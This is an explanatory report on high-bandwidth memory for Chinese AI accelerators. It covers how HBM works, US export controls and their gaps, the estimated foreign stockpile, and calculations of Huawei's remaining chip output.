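# High-bandwidth memory supply for Chinese AI accelerators through 2030

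## What is high-bandwidth memory, and why do AI accelerators need it?

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is computer memory that sits right beside a processor and sends it data much faster than ordinary memory can. It is used mainly in AI accelerators, the chips that train and run large language models. Three companies make almost all of it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. The US government has restricted its sale to China since December 2024, and Chinese memory makers are only beginning to produce their own. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, regards HBM as the main bottleneck on production at Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. How many accelerators China can build in the next few years therefore depends heavily on how much HBM its companies can obtain or make.

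### How a stack works

DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) is the ordinary working memory of computers and phones. A factory makes it by printing circuits on a round silicon wafer and cutting the wafer into small rectangles called dies. In a conventional server, the DRAM sits in its own packages on the circuit board, and a fairly narrow set of wires links it to the processor.

HBM also uses DRAM dies, but arranges them in a stack, usually with 8 or 12 DRAM layers. Through-silicon vias (TSVs), vertical copper connections that run through the dies, link the layers. A logic chip at the bottom of the stack, called the base die, passes data between the DRAM layers and the processor. Thinning and joining the dies is delicate, and manufacturers lose some of their output during these steps.

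The stack then goes next to the processor on an interposer, usually a piece of silicon with dense copper wiring but no working circuits. An ordinary circuit board could not hold the thousands of fine wires that the connection needs. Mounting the processor and memory together this way is a form of advanced packaging, and the finished package is the accelerator. The survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) lists packaging capacity and the shortage of HBM itself as recurring limits on accelerator production. Nvidia's Blackwell has two large processor dies and eight stacks. Huawei's main 2025 model, the Ascend 910C, also has eight stacks, according to Grunewald and Akula's *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026).

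The speed comes mostly from the width of the connection. An HBM3 stack has 1,024 data pins, and JEDEC, the industry body that sets memory standards, allows each pin up to 6.4 gigabits per second. At eight bits to the byte, that gives 819 gigabytes per second (GB/s) per stack. HBM4 has twice as many pins, each somewhat faster, which brings a stack to about 2 terabytes per second (TB/s). *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) lists 51 GB/s for a module of LPDDR5, the low-power DRAM used in phones. One HBM4 stack running at a moderate 1,638 GB/s matches 32 such modules.

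SK Hynix built the first HBM chip in 2013, after working with the American chip designer AMD, and the first product to use it was a graphics processor for video games. The table lists the four generations that matter for Chinese supply. The years and bandwidths come from Ma and Patterson, and the HBM3E capacities come from SK hynix (2024). The capacities are for typical products, which hold less than the standards allow. For example, the HBM4 standard allows up to 64 GB per stack, but the 12-high samples that SK Hynix sent to customers in 2025 held 36 GB, as TechPowerUp reported.

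| Generation | Introduced | Typical stack | Capacity | Peak bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2E | 2019 | 8 dies of 2 GB | 16 GB | 0.46 TB/s |
| HBM3 | 2022 | 8 or 12 dies of 2 GB | 16 or 24 GB | 0.82 TB/s |
| HBM3E | 2023 | 8 or 12 dies of 3 GB | 24 or 36 GB | 1.25 TB/s |
| HBM4 | 2026 | 12 dies of 3 GB | 36 GB | 2.0 TB/s |

Between HBM2E and HBM4, bandwidth per stack rose more than fourfold, while typical capacity slightly more than doubled. A company limited to older stacks therefore loses proportionally more bandwidth than capacity. A count of stacks is also hard to interpret without knowing their generation.

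### Why bandwidth limits decoding

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. This stage is called decode. To produce each token, the processor needs the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training has fixed. There are too many of them to keep on the processor die, so they have to come in from memory again for every token. With them comes the key-value cache, a store of intermediate results for the text so far. When a chip serves a single user, the shortest possible time per token follows directly, as Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, sets out:

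time per token = (bytes of weights + bytes of cache) ÷ memory bandwidth

Huawei's Ascend 950PR and 950DT accelerators use the same processor die but different memory. The 950PR has 128 GB at 1.6 TB/s, while the 950DT, due in late 2026, has 144 GB at 4 TB/s. Suppose each runs a model with 70 billion weights stored at one byte apiece, or 70 GB in total, and the cache is small enough to ignore.

- **Ascend 950PR:** 1,600 GB/s ÷ 70 GB = about 23 tokens per second.
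- **Ascend 950DT:** 4,000 GB/s ÷ 70 GB = about 57 tokens per second.

The processor's arithmetic speed barely affects this result. Each token requires roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight, so generating 57 tokens per second takes about 8 trillion operations per second. The die can perform about 1,000 trillion at this precision, so more than 99% of its capacity would go unused. SK Hynix uses the same calculation to advertise its memory. WhatPSU's *SK hynix Inc. Announces Mass Production of 12-Layer HBM3E Product* repeats the company's statement that a processor with four HBM3E stacks can read all of Meta's Llama 3 70B model 35 times a second, which is consistent with two bytes per weight.

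These figures are ceilings, and real systems can fall well short of them. Chen timed models of 7 to 8 billion weights on four Nvidia chips. In the main test, the L4, which has 300 GB/s of memory bandwidth, reached 81% of its ceiling, while the H100, Nvidia's 2022 flagship, has 3,350 GB/s and reached 27%. Part of the shortfall came from the time the host computer spends launching each small operation. Removing most of that overhead sped up the H100 by 26% and the L4 by 3%. This fixed delay should matter less for a 70 GB model, where every step takes several times longer. However, Chen didn't test models of that size or Huawei chips, so the 2.5-fold difference between the two Ascends is best read as a difference between their ceilings.

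Operators ease this limit by batching, which means decoding for many users at once so that each reading of the weights serves them all. Batching requires more memory capacity because every user needs a separate cache, as *SPAD* (2025), a proposal for specialised decode chips, points out. *BOOST* (2026) puts the cache of DeepSeek R1, a large Chinese model, at 1 GB per user for a context of about 32,000 tokens. If the 70 GB model in the example needed the same, the 950DT would have room for 74 users. It could read its entire memory in 36 milliseconds and would produce at most about 2,060 tokens per second in total. The 950PR would have room for 58 users, take 80 milliseconds and produce at most about 725 tokens per second. Batching makes both chips far more productive, but it widens the 950DT's lead from 2.5 to 2.8 times, because the 950DT has more capacity as well as more bandwidth. Even at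 2,060 tokens per second, computing with the weights would use less than a third of the die's peak arithmetic throughput.

### Prefill, training and the need for capacity

Before a model can answer, it has to process the prompt, a stage called prefill. All the prompt's tokens are known from the start, so the processor can work on them together and use each weight thousands of times after reading it once. For a prompt of 10,000 tokens, the 70-billion-weight model needs about 1,400 trillion operations, which take 1.4 seconds at the 950PR's peak speed, while reading the weights once takes 0.04 seconds. Faster memory would therefore hardly help. In practice, software often splits long prompts into chunks and moves intermediate results in and out of memory, which narrows the gap, but it remains wide. *FengHuang* (2025) reports that decode moves roughly 100 times as many bytes per operation as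 prefill in Alibaba's Qwen3. The paper also notes that in newer, sparser models, some prefill work is getting closer to being limited by memory speed too.

Training resembles prefill in this respect, Ma and Patterson explain, because it also processes whole sequences at once. It is usually limited by arithmetic.

This difference lets a chip designer reserve the fastest memory for the work that needs it. Huawei offers the 950PR for prefill and recommendation systems, and puts faster memory in the 950DT. The company calls both memories HBM, though Epoch AI thinks the 950PR's is closer to LPDDR. Reasoning models limit the benefit because they write long chains of intermediate text before they answer, and they write all of it during decode. As these models spread, a growing share of the work is decode, the stage where slow memory reduces performance most.

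Whatever the bandwidth, every stage needs enough memory to hold the model's weights. Ma and Patterson observe that memory capacity therefore sets the minimum amount of hardware that can hold a model. DeepSeek R1's 670 GB of weights would need at least six 950PRs or five 950DTs, not counting memory for users' caches. R1 is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning that it uses only some of its weights for any one token. This reduces the bytes read per token when few people are using the model, but all the weights must still be in memory. Training needs even more memory because the system must also store gradients, the optimiser's running averages and intermediate results.

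### Who makes it and who needs it

Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) puts SK Hynix's share of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026 at 50%, Samsung's at 33% and Micron's at 18% (the total exceeds 100% because of rounding). A year earlier, SK Hynix had 64% and Samsung 15%. Samsung may since have overtaken SK Hynix. 권's *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (2026) reports an estimate by the investment bank Bernstein that Samsung's HBM revenue was $8.7 billion in the third quarter and SK Hynix's was $7.6 billion. Bernstein inferred these figures from South Korean regional export statistics, so they are less reliable than company accounts.

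Huawei, the telecommunications and electronics group, is the largest Chinese supplier of accelerators. It shipped about 812,000 in 2025, according to figures from the market researcher IDC cited in 腾讯科技's *华为“韬定律”新进展* (2026). Cambricon, a specialist designer of AI chips, shipped about 116,000. CXMT (ChangXin Memory Technologies) is China's largest DRAM maker and the country's main hope for domestic HBM.

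Producing DRAM in volume is evidently not enough to make a company an HBM supplier. CXMT took 10% of world DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and 9% in the third, according to Counterpoint figures in 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026), but it does not appear in Counterpoint's breakdown of HBM revenue. By October 2026, it had sent HBM3E samples to Chinese chip designers and was about to begin limited production, according to Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026).

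### From wafer to accelerator

Estimates of HBM supply come in four units: wafers, dies, stacks and accelerators. Analysts usually measure a factory's capacity in wafer starts per month, the number of wafers on which it begins work. Each wafer yields some hundreds of dies, 8 or 12 good dies go into a stack, and several stacks go into an accelerator. Some units fail at every step, and the share that comes out usable is the yield of that step. Put together:

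accelerators = wafers × dies per wafer ÷ dies per stack ÷ stacks per accelerator × the yields of all the steps

An Ascend 910C with eight 8-high stacks contains 64 DRAM dies, plus eight base dies. For a given amount of memory, the number of DRAM dies depends on each die's capacity, not the height of the stacks. An accelerator with 144 GB could use six stacks of 24 GB or four of 36 GB, and would need 48 dies of 3 GB either way. With the older 2 GB dies, it would need 72.

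Confusing dies with stacks can change an estimate several times over. Grunewald and Akula guess that China will make about 7 million HBM "dies" in 2026, enough for some 600,000 accelerators if each uses eight stacks and 70% of the packaged chips work. That arithmetic holds only if the 7 million are finished stacks (7 million ÷ 8 × 0.7 ≈ 610,000). If they are single dies, with eight to a stack, they would be enough for about 77,000 accelerators.

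## What do the US export controls on this memory forbid, and what do they leave open?

Chinese companies can buy HBM stacks from the three foreign makers, or Chinese factories can make them, largely with foreign equipment. US export controls restrict both routes. They forbid nearly all direct sales of HBM to Chinese companies but leave CXMT considerable room to buy equipment. They also treat memory inside a finished chip differently from memory sold on its own.

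### The December 2024 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls, announced the restrictions on 2 December 2024. The text is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). It creates a category of controlled goods, numbered 3A090.c, for memory with a bandwidth density above 2 GB/s per square millimetre:

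bandwidth density = bandwidth of the stack ÷ area of the stack

The Bureau chose density over total bandwidth so that a chip designer could not escape the control by using more but smaller stacks. The category also includes memory that departs from the JEDEC standards if it exceeds the threshold, so a foreign supplier can't avoid the rule by designing a custom product for a Chinese customer.

Exporters need a licence to send this memory to China, Macau or any other country under a US arms embargo. They also need one to send it elsewhere if they know the recipient has its headquarters or parent company in China. The rule sets a presumption of denial for Chinese companies and a presumption of approval for the Chinese operations of companies based outside the embargoed countries. Similar requirements apply to the software and technology for making HBM.

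SK Hynix and Samsung are South Korean, so the control depends on US jurisdiction over foreign goods. The United States claims that jurisdiction through foreign direct product rules, which cover certain items made abroad with American technology, software or tools. The December rule brings HBM under the existing foreign direct product rule for advanced computing chips. In a separate passage on equipment, the Bureau presumes that every integrated circuit was made with at least one qualifying American tool. If that is right, the rule covers nearly all foreign HBM.

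The rule covers HBM2E, the oldest generation in the table above, although secondary accounts disagree on this. The Bureau of Industry and Security states that all HBM stacks in production at the time exceeded the threshold. An HBM2E stack with a peak bandwidth of 460 GB/s would have to occupy 230 square millimetres to get down to the limit. If it occupies a more typical area of about 110 square millimetres, its bandwidth density is 4.2 GB/s per square millimetre, about twice the threshold.

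### The licence exception

Memory makers sell HBM separately from processors. Micron, for example, ships HBM2E as a tested stack, and the customer's packaging contractor joins it to the processor. Some of those contractors work in China for foreign clients, so an exception in the rule lets slower memory reach them without a licence.

The exception covers only memory with a bandwidth density below 3.3 GB/s per square millimetre. On the footprint assumed above, that limit is about 363 GB/s per stack, so full-speed HBM2E does not qualify. The exporter must be based in the United States or a listed allied country. The chip's designer must buy the memory directly, and the exporter must ship it straight to the packaging site, without going through a distributor.

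The remaining conditions depend on who owns the packaging site. A packaging company from the United States or an allied country must confirm in writing that it has packaged the memory and sent it to the designer. Any other packaging company, including a Chinese one, must return the finished chips to the exporter, who counts the stacks in them. If more than 1% are missing, the exporter must resolve the discrepancy before sending the chips on or shipping more memory. If it can't, it must report the discrepancy to the Bureau within 60 days. In general, the finished chips must stay below the US performance limits for advanced processors.

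A temporary general licence also covers some HBM that goes into products for non-Chinese companies to use outside China. Under the December 2024 text, the licence expires on 31 December 2026.

### The month's delay and the finished-chip exclusion

The rule took effect on the day of its announcement, but exporters did not have to comply with the HBM provisions until 31 December. The Bureau wanted to give companies time to classify their products. Chinese companies used the delay to import millions of Samsung stacks, according to Grunewald and Akula, who add that US officials had already been signalling the controls for nine months.

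The definition of the controlled product leaves a more lasting gap. Category 3A090.c excludes HBM packaged together with a logic chip if the main function of the combined product is processing. A stack attached only to its base die still counts as memory. The Bureau reasons that other controls already apply to finished processors. But those controls depend on a processor's computing performance and its performance per unit of area, not on the memory packaged with it. A processor too weak to need a licence could therefore include HBM that would need one if sold alone.

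Several Taiwanese companies reportedly took advantage of this in late 2024 and early 2025 by loosely attaching Samsung HBM to very simple processors so that buyers in China could remove it. Grunewald and Akula report that the research firm SemiAnalysis considers the breach contained because the companies' revenues have returned to normal. This evidence is indirect and doesn't rule out other companies doing the same.

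Some HBM also enters China inside chips that the US government allows. The Trump administration decided to let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's H200, an accelerator with considerably more memory bandwidth than its Chinese competitors. Each H200 adds to China's computing power, but it does not help Huawei build more Ascends unless someone removes the memory.

### Equipment for making HBM

The December rule is also meant to slow Chinese production, through two new foreign direct product rules on chipmaking equipment. One covers a short list of advanced tools going to any buyer in China. The other covers a broader range of tools, but only those going to certain companies on the Entity List, the US list of foreign organisations that need a licence to buy American goods. Both apply to a foreign tool that merely contains a chip made with American equipment. Grunewald and Akula conclude that this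 effectively captures the whole supply chain outside China.

The Bureau then exempted exports from countries with comparable controls, including Japan and the Netherlands. Both countries restrict the most advanced immersion lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on wafers, but still allow sales of older models to China. Chinese factories can print finer features on the older machines by exposing each layer several times, although this is slower and causes more defects.

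The rule also omits equipment for hybrid bonding, a later production step that joins dies copper to copper without solder bumps, although it covers etching tools for making and exposing TSVs. Hybrid bonding makes a stack thinner and reduces its power use. Grunewald and Akula expect it to be critical for future generations of HBM, so the omission probably matters more for what China can make late in the decade than for its output now.

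The Bureau closed one gap by changing its definition of advanced DRAM. Before December 2024, DRAM counted as advanced if its half-pitch, a measure of how finely a factory prints circuits, was 18 nanometres or less. A factory could stay above that limit and still pack in more memory by using a more compact cell or stacking the dies. Under the December rule, DRAM is advanced if each memory cell is smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres or if the product holds more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre. The second measure uses the capacity of the whole stack, so it covers HBM. As a result, a supplier can need a licence to equip a Chinese HBM line even if the factory's owner is not on the Entity List. The December thresholds above are the original figures; the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) amended parts of the rule the following month.

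### CXMT's legal position

CXMT is not on the list, although the Bureau added 140 other companies in December 2024. Grunewald and Akula attribute its omission to Japanese lobbying on behalf of Tokyo Electron, an equipment maker that earns 45% of its revenue in China. Reports in May 2025 suggested that the Bureau was again considering listing CXMT. In June 2026, Reuters reported that the administration had held off on listing it, along with the AI company DeepSeek and more than 100 others that officials had flagged as security risks.

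As of 12 November 2026, the US had added no company to the Entity List since October 2025, the longest such gap in more than a decade (Shepardson, 2026, *Trump’s Commerce chief Lutnick criticized over chip exports after Nvidia CEO resignation*). That day, Senator Tom Cotton, the Republican chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, urged Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to bar CXMT from the US market and cut off its access to American technology.

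CXMT does appear on a different list, the Pentagon's Section 1260H list of Chinese companies with alleged military ties. This listing limits the Pentagon's own dealings with CXMT but does not stop anyone from selling it equipment. CXMT sued in a Washington federal court on 28 August 2026 to get off the list. At the time, it was trying to use the global memory shortage to expand abroad, according to *CXMT's global DRAM push runs into US curbs* (Wang, 2026). Mark Shi, a compliance lawyer in Shanghai, thinks recent rulings in favour of other Chinese companies show that judges will scrutinise the government's evidence (*CXMT joins growing list of Chinese tech firms suing US Pentagon*, 2026). A victory would help CXMT's reputation with foreign customers but would not change the export controls.

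The existing restrictions on advanced factories depend on what a supplier knows about how its goods will be used, and CXMT uses much of the same equipment to make ordinary DRAM and HBM. Adding CXMT to the Entity List would restrict supplies to the company whatever it was making, and could also extend the controls to a broader range of foreign tools.

A listing would leave the exemptions for Japan and the Netherlands in place, so Tokyo Electron could still sell many tools from Japan. CXMT also bought equipment in advance, and one analysis that Grunewald and Akula cite estimates that it has enough for HBM production through 2026 or 2027. A listing now would therefore mostly constrain expansion after that.

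### The dispute over tighter controls

Grunewald and Akula propose that the United States list CXMT, control hybrid bonding equipment and press the Netherlands to stop the servicing of lithography machines already in China. They also want the Bureau of Industry and Security to warn packaging companies about products with easily removable HBM, and to give much less notice of future rules. To strengthen enforcement, they support raising the Bureau's budget by 60% to $303 million and passing the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a bipartisan bill from April 2025 that would reward whistleblowers with money from penalties. In general, they argue that controls should be based on what China can make in quantity, because foreign products beyond that level relieve its shortages.

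Most of these measures need allied cooperation, and the allies have reasons to refuse. Japanese law gives the government less power to restrict sales to a named company than the US government claims for itself, and a ban on sales to CXMT would hurt one of Japan's most important equipment makers. Grunewald and Akula suggest that Washington could help Tokyo Electron find other customers or, as a last resort, withdraw Japan's exemption. They accept that moving quickly may lose some allied support but think speed matters more. But the Dutch and Japanese governments largely control servicing and older lithography machines, so antagonising them could weaken the restrictions overall.

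Lost sales are a more serious objection to controls on equipment than to controls on memory. Toolmakers can't easily replace the Chinese market, but HBM makers can readily sell elsewhere what they would have sold to China, because memory has been so scarce that DRAM prices rose by an estimated 50% in the last quarter of 2025. Sohail (2026) reports in *China's CXMT Is Betting On Customized DRAM To Circumvent U.S. Sanctions* that CXMT is turning to custom three-dimensional DRAM because sanctions have blocked its access to HBM tools, and warns of a longer-term risk that cautious South Korean suppliers could miss the opportunity. However, CXMT still plans to make HBM3E.

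Critics also argue that the controls push China towards self-sufficiency. The Bureau of Industry and Security provides some support for this, reporting that China responded to earlier equipment controls by funding research, building more factories and subsidising domestic toolmakers. But it also notes that Chinese leaders had pursued an independent chip industry for decades, so the controls have probably strengthened an existing policy. They also give Chinese chip designers a reason to accept domestic HBM that they might otherwise reject. It is unclear how much this has sped up CXMT's progress, because the same controls have also made equipment harder to obtain.

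The decision to allow H200 sales rests partly on the argument that Chinese companies able to buy American accelerators will buy fewer from Huawei. Grunewald and Akula see no conflict between this argument and strict HBM controls, because they think a memory shortage limits how many competitive chips Huawei can offer and so keeps the H200 attractive.

### Trade talks and the rules of late 2026

Diplomacy has slowed further restrictions. In August 2025, the Financial Times reported that China wanted the United States to relax its HBM controls as part of a trade deal. The following month, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended Entity List restrictions to majority-owned subsidiaries of listed companies. In November, it suspended the rule for one year as part of the talks. Days before the suspension was due to end, the Bureau's *Extension of the Suspension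 of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged it to 10 January 2027. China in turn extended its own suspension of export controls on 16 American entities by two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). The Affiliates Rule would make it harder for listed companies such as Huawei to buy through subsidiaries, but it would not affect CXMT unless the Bureau listed CXMT first.

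The administration has nevertheless tightened controls on finished accelerators. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence to export advanced chips for foreign data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out that this part of the rule explicitly excludes HBM. Another part makes it harder for some chip factories and packaging companies to show that an advanced logic chip is exempt from the strictest controls. That could block some attempts to export HBM inside a supposedly permitted processor, though perhaps not attempts like those seen in Taiwan, which used very simple processors.

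## How much foreign memory was stockpiled, and how long does it last?

The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that Chinese companies acquired about 13 million foreign HBM stacks. They acquired most or all of them before the US ban took full effect. Epoch AI bases its forecast of Huawei's 2026 output on this estimate, and Grunewald and Akula also use it. Each Ascend 910C needs eight stacks, so 13 million would be enough for about 1.6 million chips, but only if Huawei got every stack and lost none in packaging.

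### Where the 13 million came from

*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, SemiAnalysis, September 2025) has the most detailed breakdown. It puts Samsung's direct sales to China at 11.4 million stacks. Samsung shipped 7 million of those in December 2024, just before exporters had to comply with the rule, and presumably shipped the other 4.4 million earlier. The remaining 1.6 million of the 13 million total came from other suppliers or were shipped by other methods.

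An earlier SemiAnalysis report, *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, April 2025), gave the same total of 13 million stacks but described them all as Huawei's own stock, obtained through Samsung before any ban. Grunewald and Akula also attribute the whole total to Samsung, with 6 million stacks that Huawei and Baidu bought before the announcement and 7 million in the month after it. Their 6 million equals Samsung's earlier 4.4 million plus the 1.6 million from elsewhere, so they probably counted other suppliers' memory as Samsung's.

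If the 1.6 million stacks include memory that arrived attached to simple processors, some of them reached China after the ban. Epoch AI treats all 13 million as bought before the ban and adds smuggled memory separately, so it may be counting some stacks twice.

The seven million stacks shipped in four weeks contained 56 million DRAM dies, at eight per stack. If a die occupies about 110 square millimetres, a standard 300-millimetre wafer holds fewer than 600, so the shipment used about 100,000 wafers even if every die worked. Samsung can't have made all this after 2 December, because Epoch AI allows five months to get from a fresh wafer to a finished accelerator, and making the stacks takes up much of that time. Most of the memory must already have been in storage or in production, which is plausible given how much warning there had been.

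### Why Samsung had memory to sell

Samsung had HBM available for China because it had largely failed to sell it to Western accelerator makers, and it struggled for years to get Nvidia's approval. The Korea Times (2025) cites a Bloomberg report that Samsung's 8-high HBM3E passed Nvidia's tests only in December 2024, the same month as the rush to China.

SK Hynix, one of Samsung's competitors, had already sold all of its HBM output for 2024 and almost all of it for 2025, as Yang, Potkin and Freifeld reported in *Chinese firms stockpile high-end Samsung chips as they await new US curbs* (2024). Micron, another competitor, had stayed out of the Chinese HBM market since 2023. Chinese buyers mostly wanted HBM2E, which was then two generations old and of little interest to Nvidia. One of the reporters' sources said China accounted for about 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of 2024.

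Huawei was the most important buyer, but Yang and colleagues also name the internet companies Baidu and Tencent, the chip design startup Haawking, and unspecified satellite manufacturers. They found the volume and value of the purchases hard to estimate, and no public source gives each buyer's share of the stock.

These purchases may not all have been legal. CSIS, a Washington think tank, argues in a passage quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* that the August 2024 leak of the US plan gave Huawei ample time to buy HBM legally. But Huawei was already on the Entity List. Patel and colleagues say that Samsung sold to other Chinese customers, who then passed the memory to Huawei, so Samsung's sales could have been lawful even if the transfers to Huawei were not.

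### What the teardowns found

TechInsights (2025), a Canadian company that takes chips apart to identify their components, completed its initial analysis of the Ascend 910C in August 2025. Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) made the results public in October. In several samples, TechInsights found processor dies from TSMC, the Taiwanese contract chipmaker, and HBM2E from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. The two companies' memory was in different samples, so Huawei can evidently build the 910C with either.

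SK Hynix told Bloomberg that it had ended all transactions with Huawei after the 2020 US restrictions. Samsung said it had no business relationship with restricted companies. Bloomberg could not establish when or how Huawei had obtained the memory. Some of the SK Hynix stacks could be several years old, since HBM2E dates from 2019, or an intermediary could have bought them later. Grunewald and Akula think Huawei relies less on SK Hynix than on Samsung. Based on SemiAnalysis's September breakdown, SK Hynix could have supplied at most 1.6 million stacks, or 12% of the total.

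The teardown is good evidence that Huawei was putting foreign HBM2E into its main 2025 product, but it can't show how much Huawei had or how much came from each maker.

### How well does other evidence support the total?

The 13 million figure rests largely on SemiAnalysis. Bloomberg's article quotes the firm on the stockpile, Epoch AI takes 13 million as its starting point, and Grunewald and Akula's figures match SemiAnalysis's on both the total and the December rush, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* supports the general picture, describing Chinese purchases before the rule as "massive volumes of HBM", but that description is too vague to test a number.

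Samsung's accounts are compatible with the estimate. Samsung reported record memory revenue for the fourth quarter of 2024, helped by higher HBM sales, and its chip division had revenue of 30.1 trillion won, or about $21 billion. Grunewald and Akula value the 7 million stacks at more than $1 billion. At the $15 per gigabyte that Epoch AI assumes for smuggled HBM, they would have cost about $1.7 billion. Based on these two values, the December sales would have been 5% to 8% of the division's revenue for the quarter, but that revenue could also have come from other products.

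The temporary gap in HBM demand that Samsung expected in the next quarter may only partly reflect earlier stockpiling. Samsung warned investors about the gap in January 2025. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung eyes chip recovery in Q2 with its improved HBM3E* (2025) quotes Kim Jae-june, a Samsung memory executive, giving two reasons: the export controls, and major customers waiting for Samsung's improved HBM. Those customers' delay would have reduced sales even if Chinese buyers had stockpiled nothing.

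Huawei's output gives a rough minimum for the stockpile. IDC's figure of about 812,000 Huawei accelerators shipped in 2025 implies that those chips contained between 3.2 million and 6.5 million stacks, depending on how many had four stacks and how many had eight. Nearly all of these stacks must have been foreign, because Chinese factories were making very little HBM at the time. The calculation assumes that every chip in IDC's count used HBM, and it leaves out packaging losses, chips made in 2024 and memory held by other companies. It is strong evidence for a stockpile of several million stacks, but it is too rough to show whether the total was 13 million or, say, 9 million.

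A stronger test could be to apply Bernstein's export-data method to South Korean trade statistics for December 2024. This might show whether exports jumped by the $1 billion or more that the estimate implies, although shipments through Taiwan or Hong Kong would complicate the test.

### What Huawei had left at the start of 2026

Epoch AI estimates the remaining stock by subtracting what Huawei had already used. It assumes that 80% of the 13 million stacks went to Huawei and that 80% of packaged accelerators worked, with the memory in the failures lost. It then deducts the stacks used in late 2024 and 2025, when Huawei made about 300,000 Ascend 910Bs, an earlier model with four stacks, and 610,000 910Cs:

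- Huawei's share: 13 million × 0.8 = 10.4 million stacks
- used in 910Bs: 300,000 × 4 ÷ 0.8 = 1.5 million stacks
- used in 910Cs: 610,000 × 8 ÷ 0.8 = 6.1 million stacks
- left over: 10.4 − 1.5 − 6.1 = 2.8 million stacks
- 910Cs still possible: 2.8 million × 0.8 ÷ 8 = 280,000

Epoch AI raises this to about 430,000 because it assumes that memory smuggled in 2025 replaced some of the stockpile in that year's production.

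The remainder is a fairly small difference between two large and uncertain numbers, so modest changes in the assumptions change it a lot. A lower packaging yield means both that Huawei used more stacks to build its earlier chips and that it gets fewer chips from what remains. Grunewald and Akula use a 70% yield in their estimate of Chinese chip output. Industry sources told CSIS that roughly 75% of 910Cs survived packaging, according to Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*. Huawei's share could also be higher than 80% if other buyers were mainly acting for it, as Patel and colleagues suggest. The table varies the packaging yield and Huawei's share, while keeping the 13 million stacks and Epoch AI's production figures fixed. It leaves out smuggled memory and rounds to the nearest 10,000.

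| Huawei's share of the stock | 910Cs left at 70% yield | At 75% yield | At 80% yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 40,000 | 90,000 | 150,000 |
| 80% | 150,000 | 220,000 | 280,000 |
| 90% | 260,000 | 340,000 | 410,000 |
| 100% | 380,000 | 460,000 | 540,000 |

An error in the original total has a similar effect. Under Epoch AI's other assumptions, raising or lowering the total by a million stacks changes the remainder by 80,000 chips. Counting only the 11.4 million stacks Samsung sold directly would cut the remainder from 280,000 chips to about 150,000, and a total of 9.5 million stacks would leave none.

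Past production is also uncertain. In late 2025, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output (summarized in IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*). That implies about 300,000 in 2025, half of what Epoch AI assumes. Using that figure leaves enough memory for 590,000 more 910Cs, almost exactly what Huawei planned to make in 2026. But if IDC's total of 812,000 chips is also right, the other half a million or so needed memory too. At four stacks each, they would reduce the 590,000 to about 480,000.

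SemiAnalysis's production figures support the opposite conclusion. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and projected 805,000 for 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. If every chip except those 910Cs had four stacks, the two years' output contained about 7.9 million stacks. At 80% yield, Huawei would have used 9.8 million, leaving enough for fewer than 60,000 more 910Cs. This calculation covers all of 2024, whereas Epoch AI's includes only the end of the year. The longer period makes sense if the 13 million stacks include memory that Chinese companies bought early in 2024 and used within months.

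### Why the old stacks don't suit the newest Ascend

Huawei can't simply use its leftover HBM2E in the Ascend 950DT. According to Epoch AI, that chip has room for only four stacks, half as many as the 910C. The stockpiled stacks hold 16 GB each, so four would provide 64 GB. The 96 GB version of the 950DT needs 24 GB per stack, and the 144 GB version needs 36 GB.

Bandwidth is a bigger obstacle. With four stacks, the 950DT needs 1 TB/s from each to reach 4 TB/s, but HBM2E peaks at 0.46 TB/s. Four HBM2E stacks would deliver about 1.8 TB/s, not much more than the 950PR gets from its slower memory. Epoch AI concludes that the 950DT needs HBM3-class memory or better. Even four stacks of standard HBM3 would fall somewhat short, at 3.3 TB/s.

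The 910C avoids this problem because its eight stacks together provide about 3.2 TB/s, so Epoch AI assigns all the remaining HBM2E to additional 910Cs. Huawei also needs processor dies for these chips. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected Huawei's stock of TSMC dies to run out within nine months. They thought SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, could produce enough to replace them, in which case memory would still run out before dies.

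### When does the stock run out?

Patel and colleagues predicted that China would exhaust its foreign HBM by the end of 2025. Their total and shipment figures alone do not imply this. If Huawei had received all 13 million stacks and wasted none, its 2024 and 2025 chips would have used 7.9 million, leaving about 5 million, enough for about 640,000 Ascend 910Cs. Under Epoch AI's assumptions about packaging losses and other buyers, Huawei would have used 9.8 million stacks and other companies would have taken 2.6 million, leaving only about 600,000.

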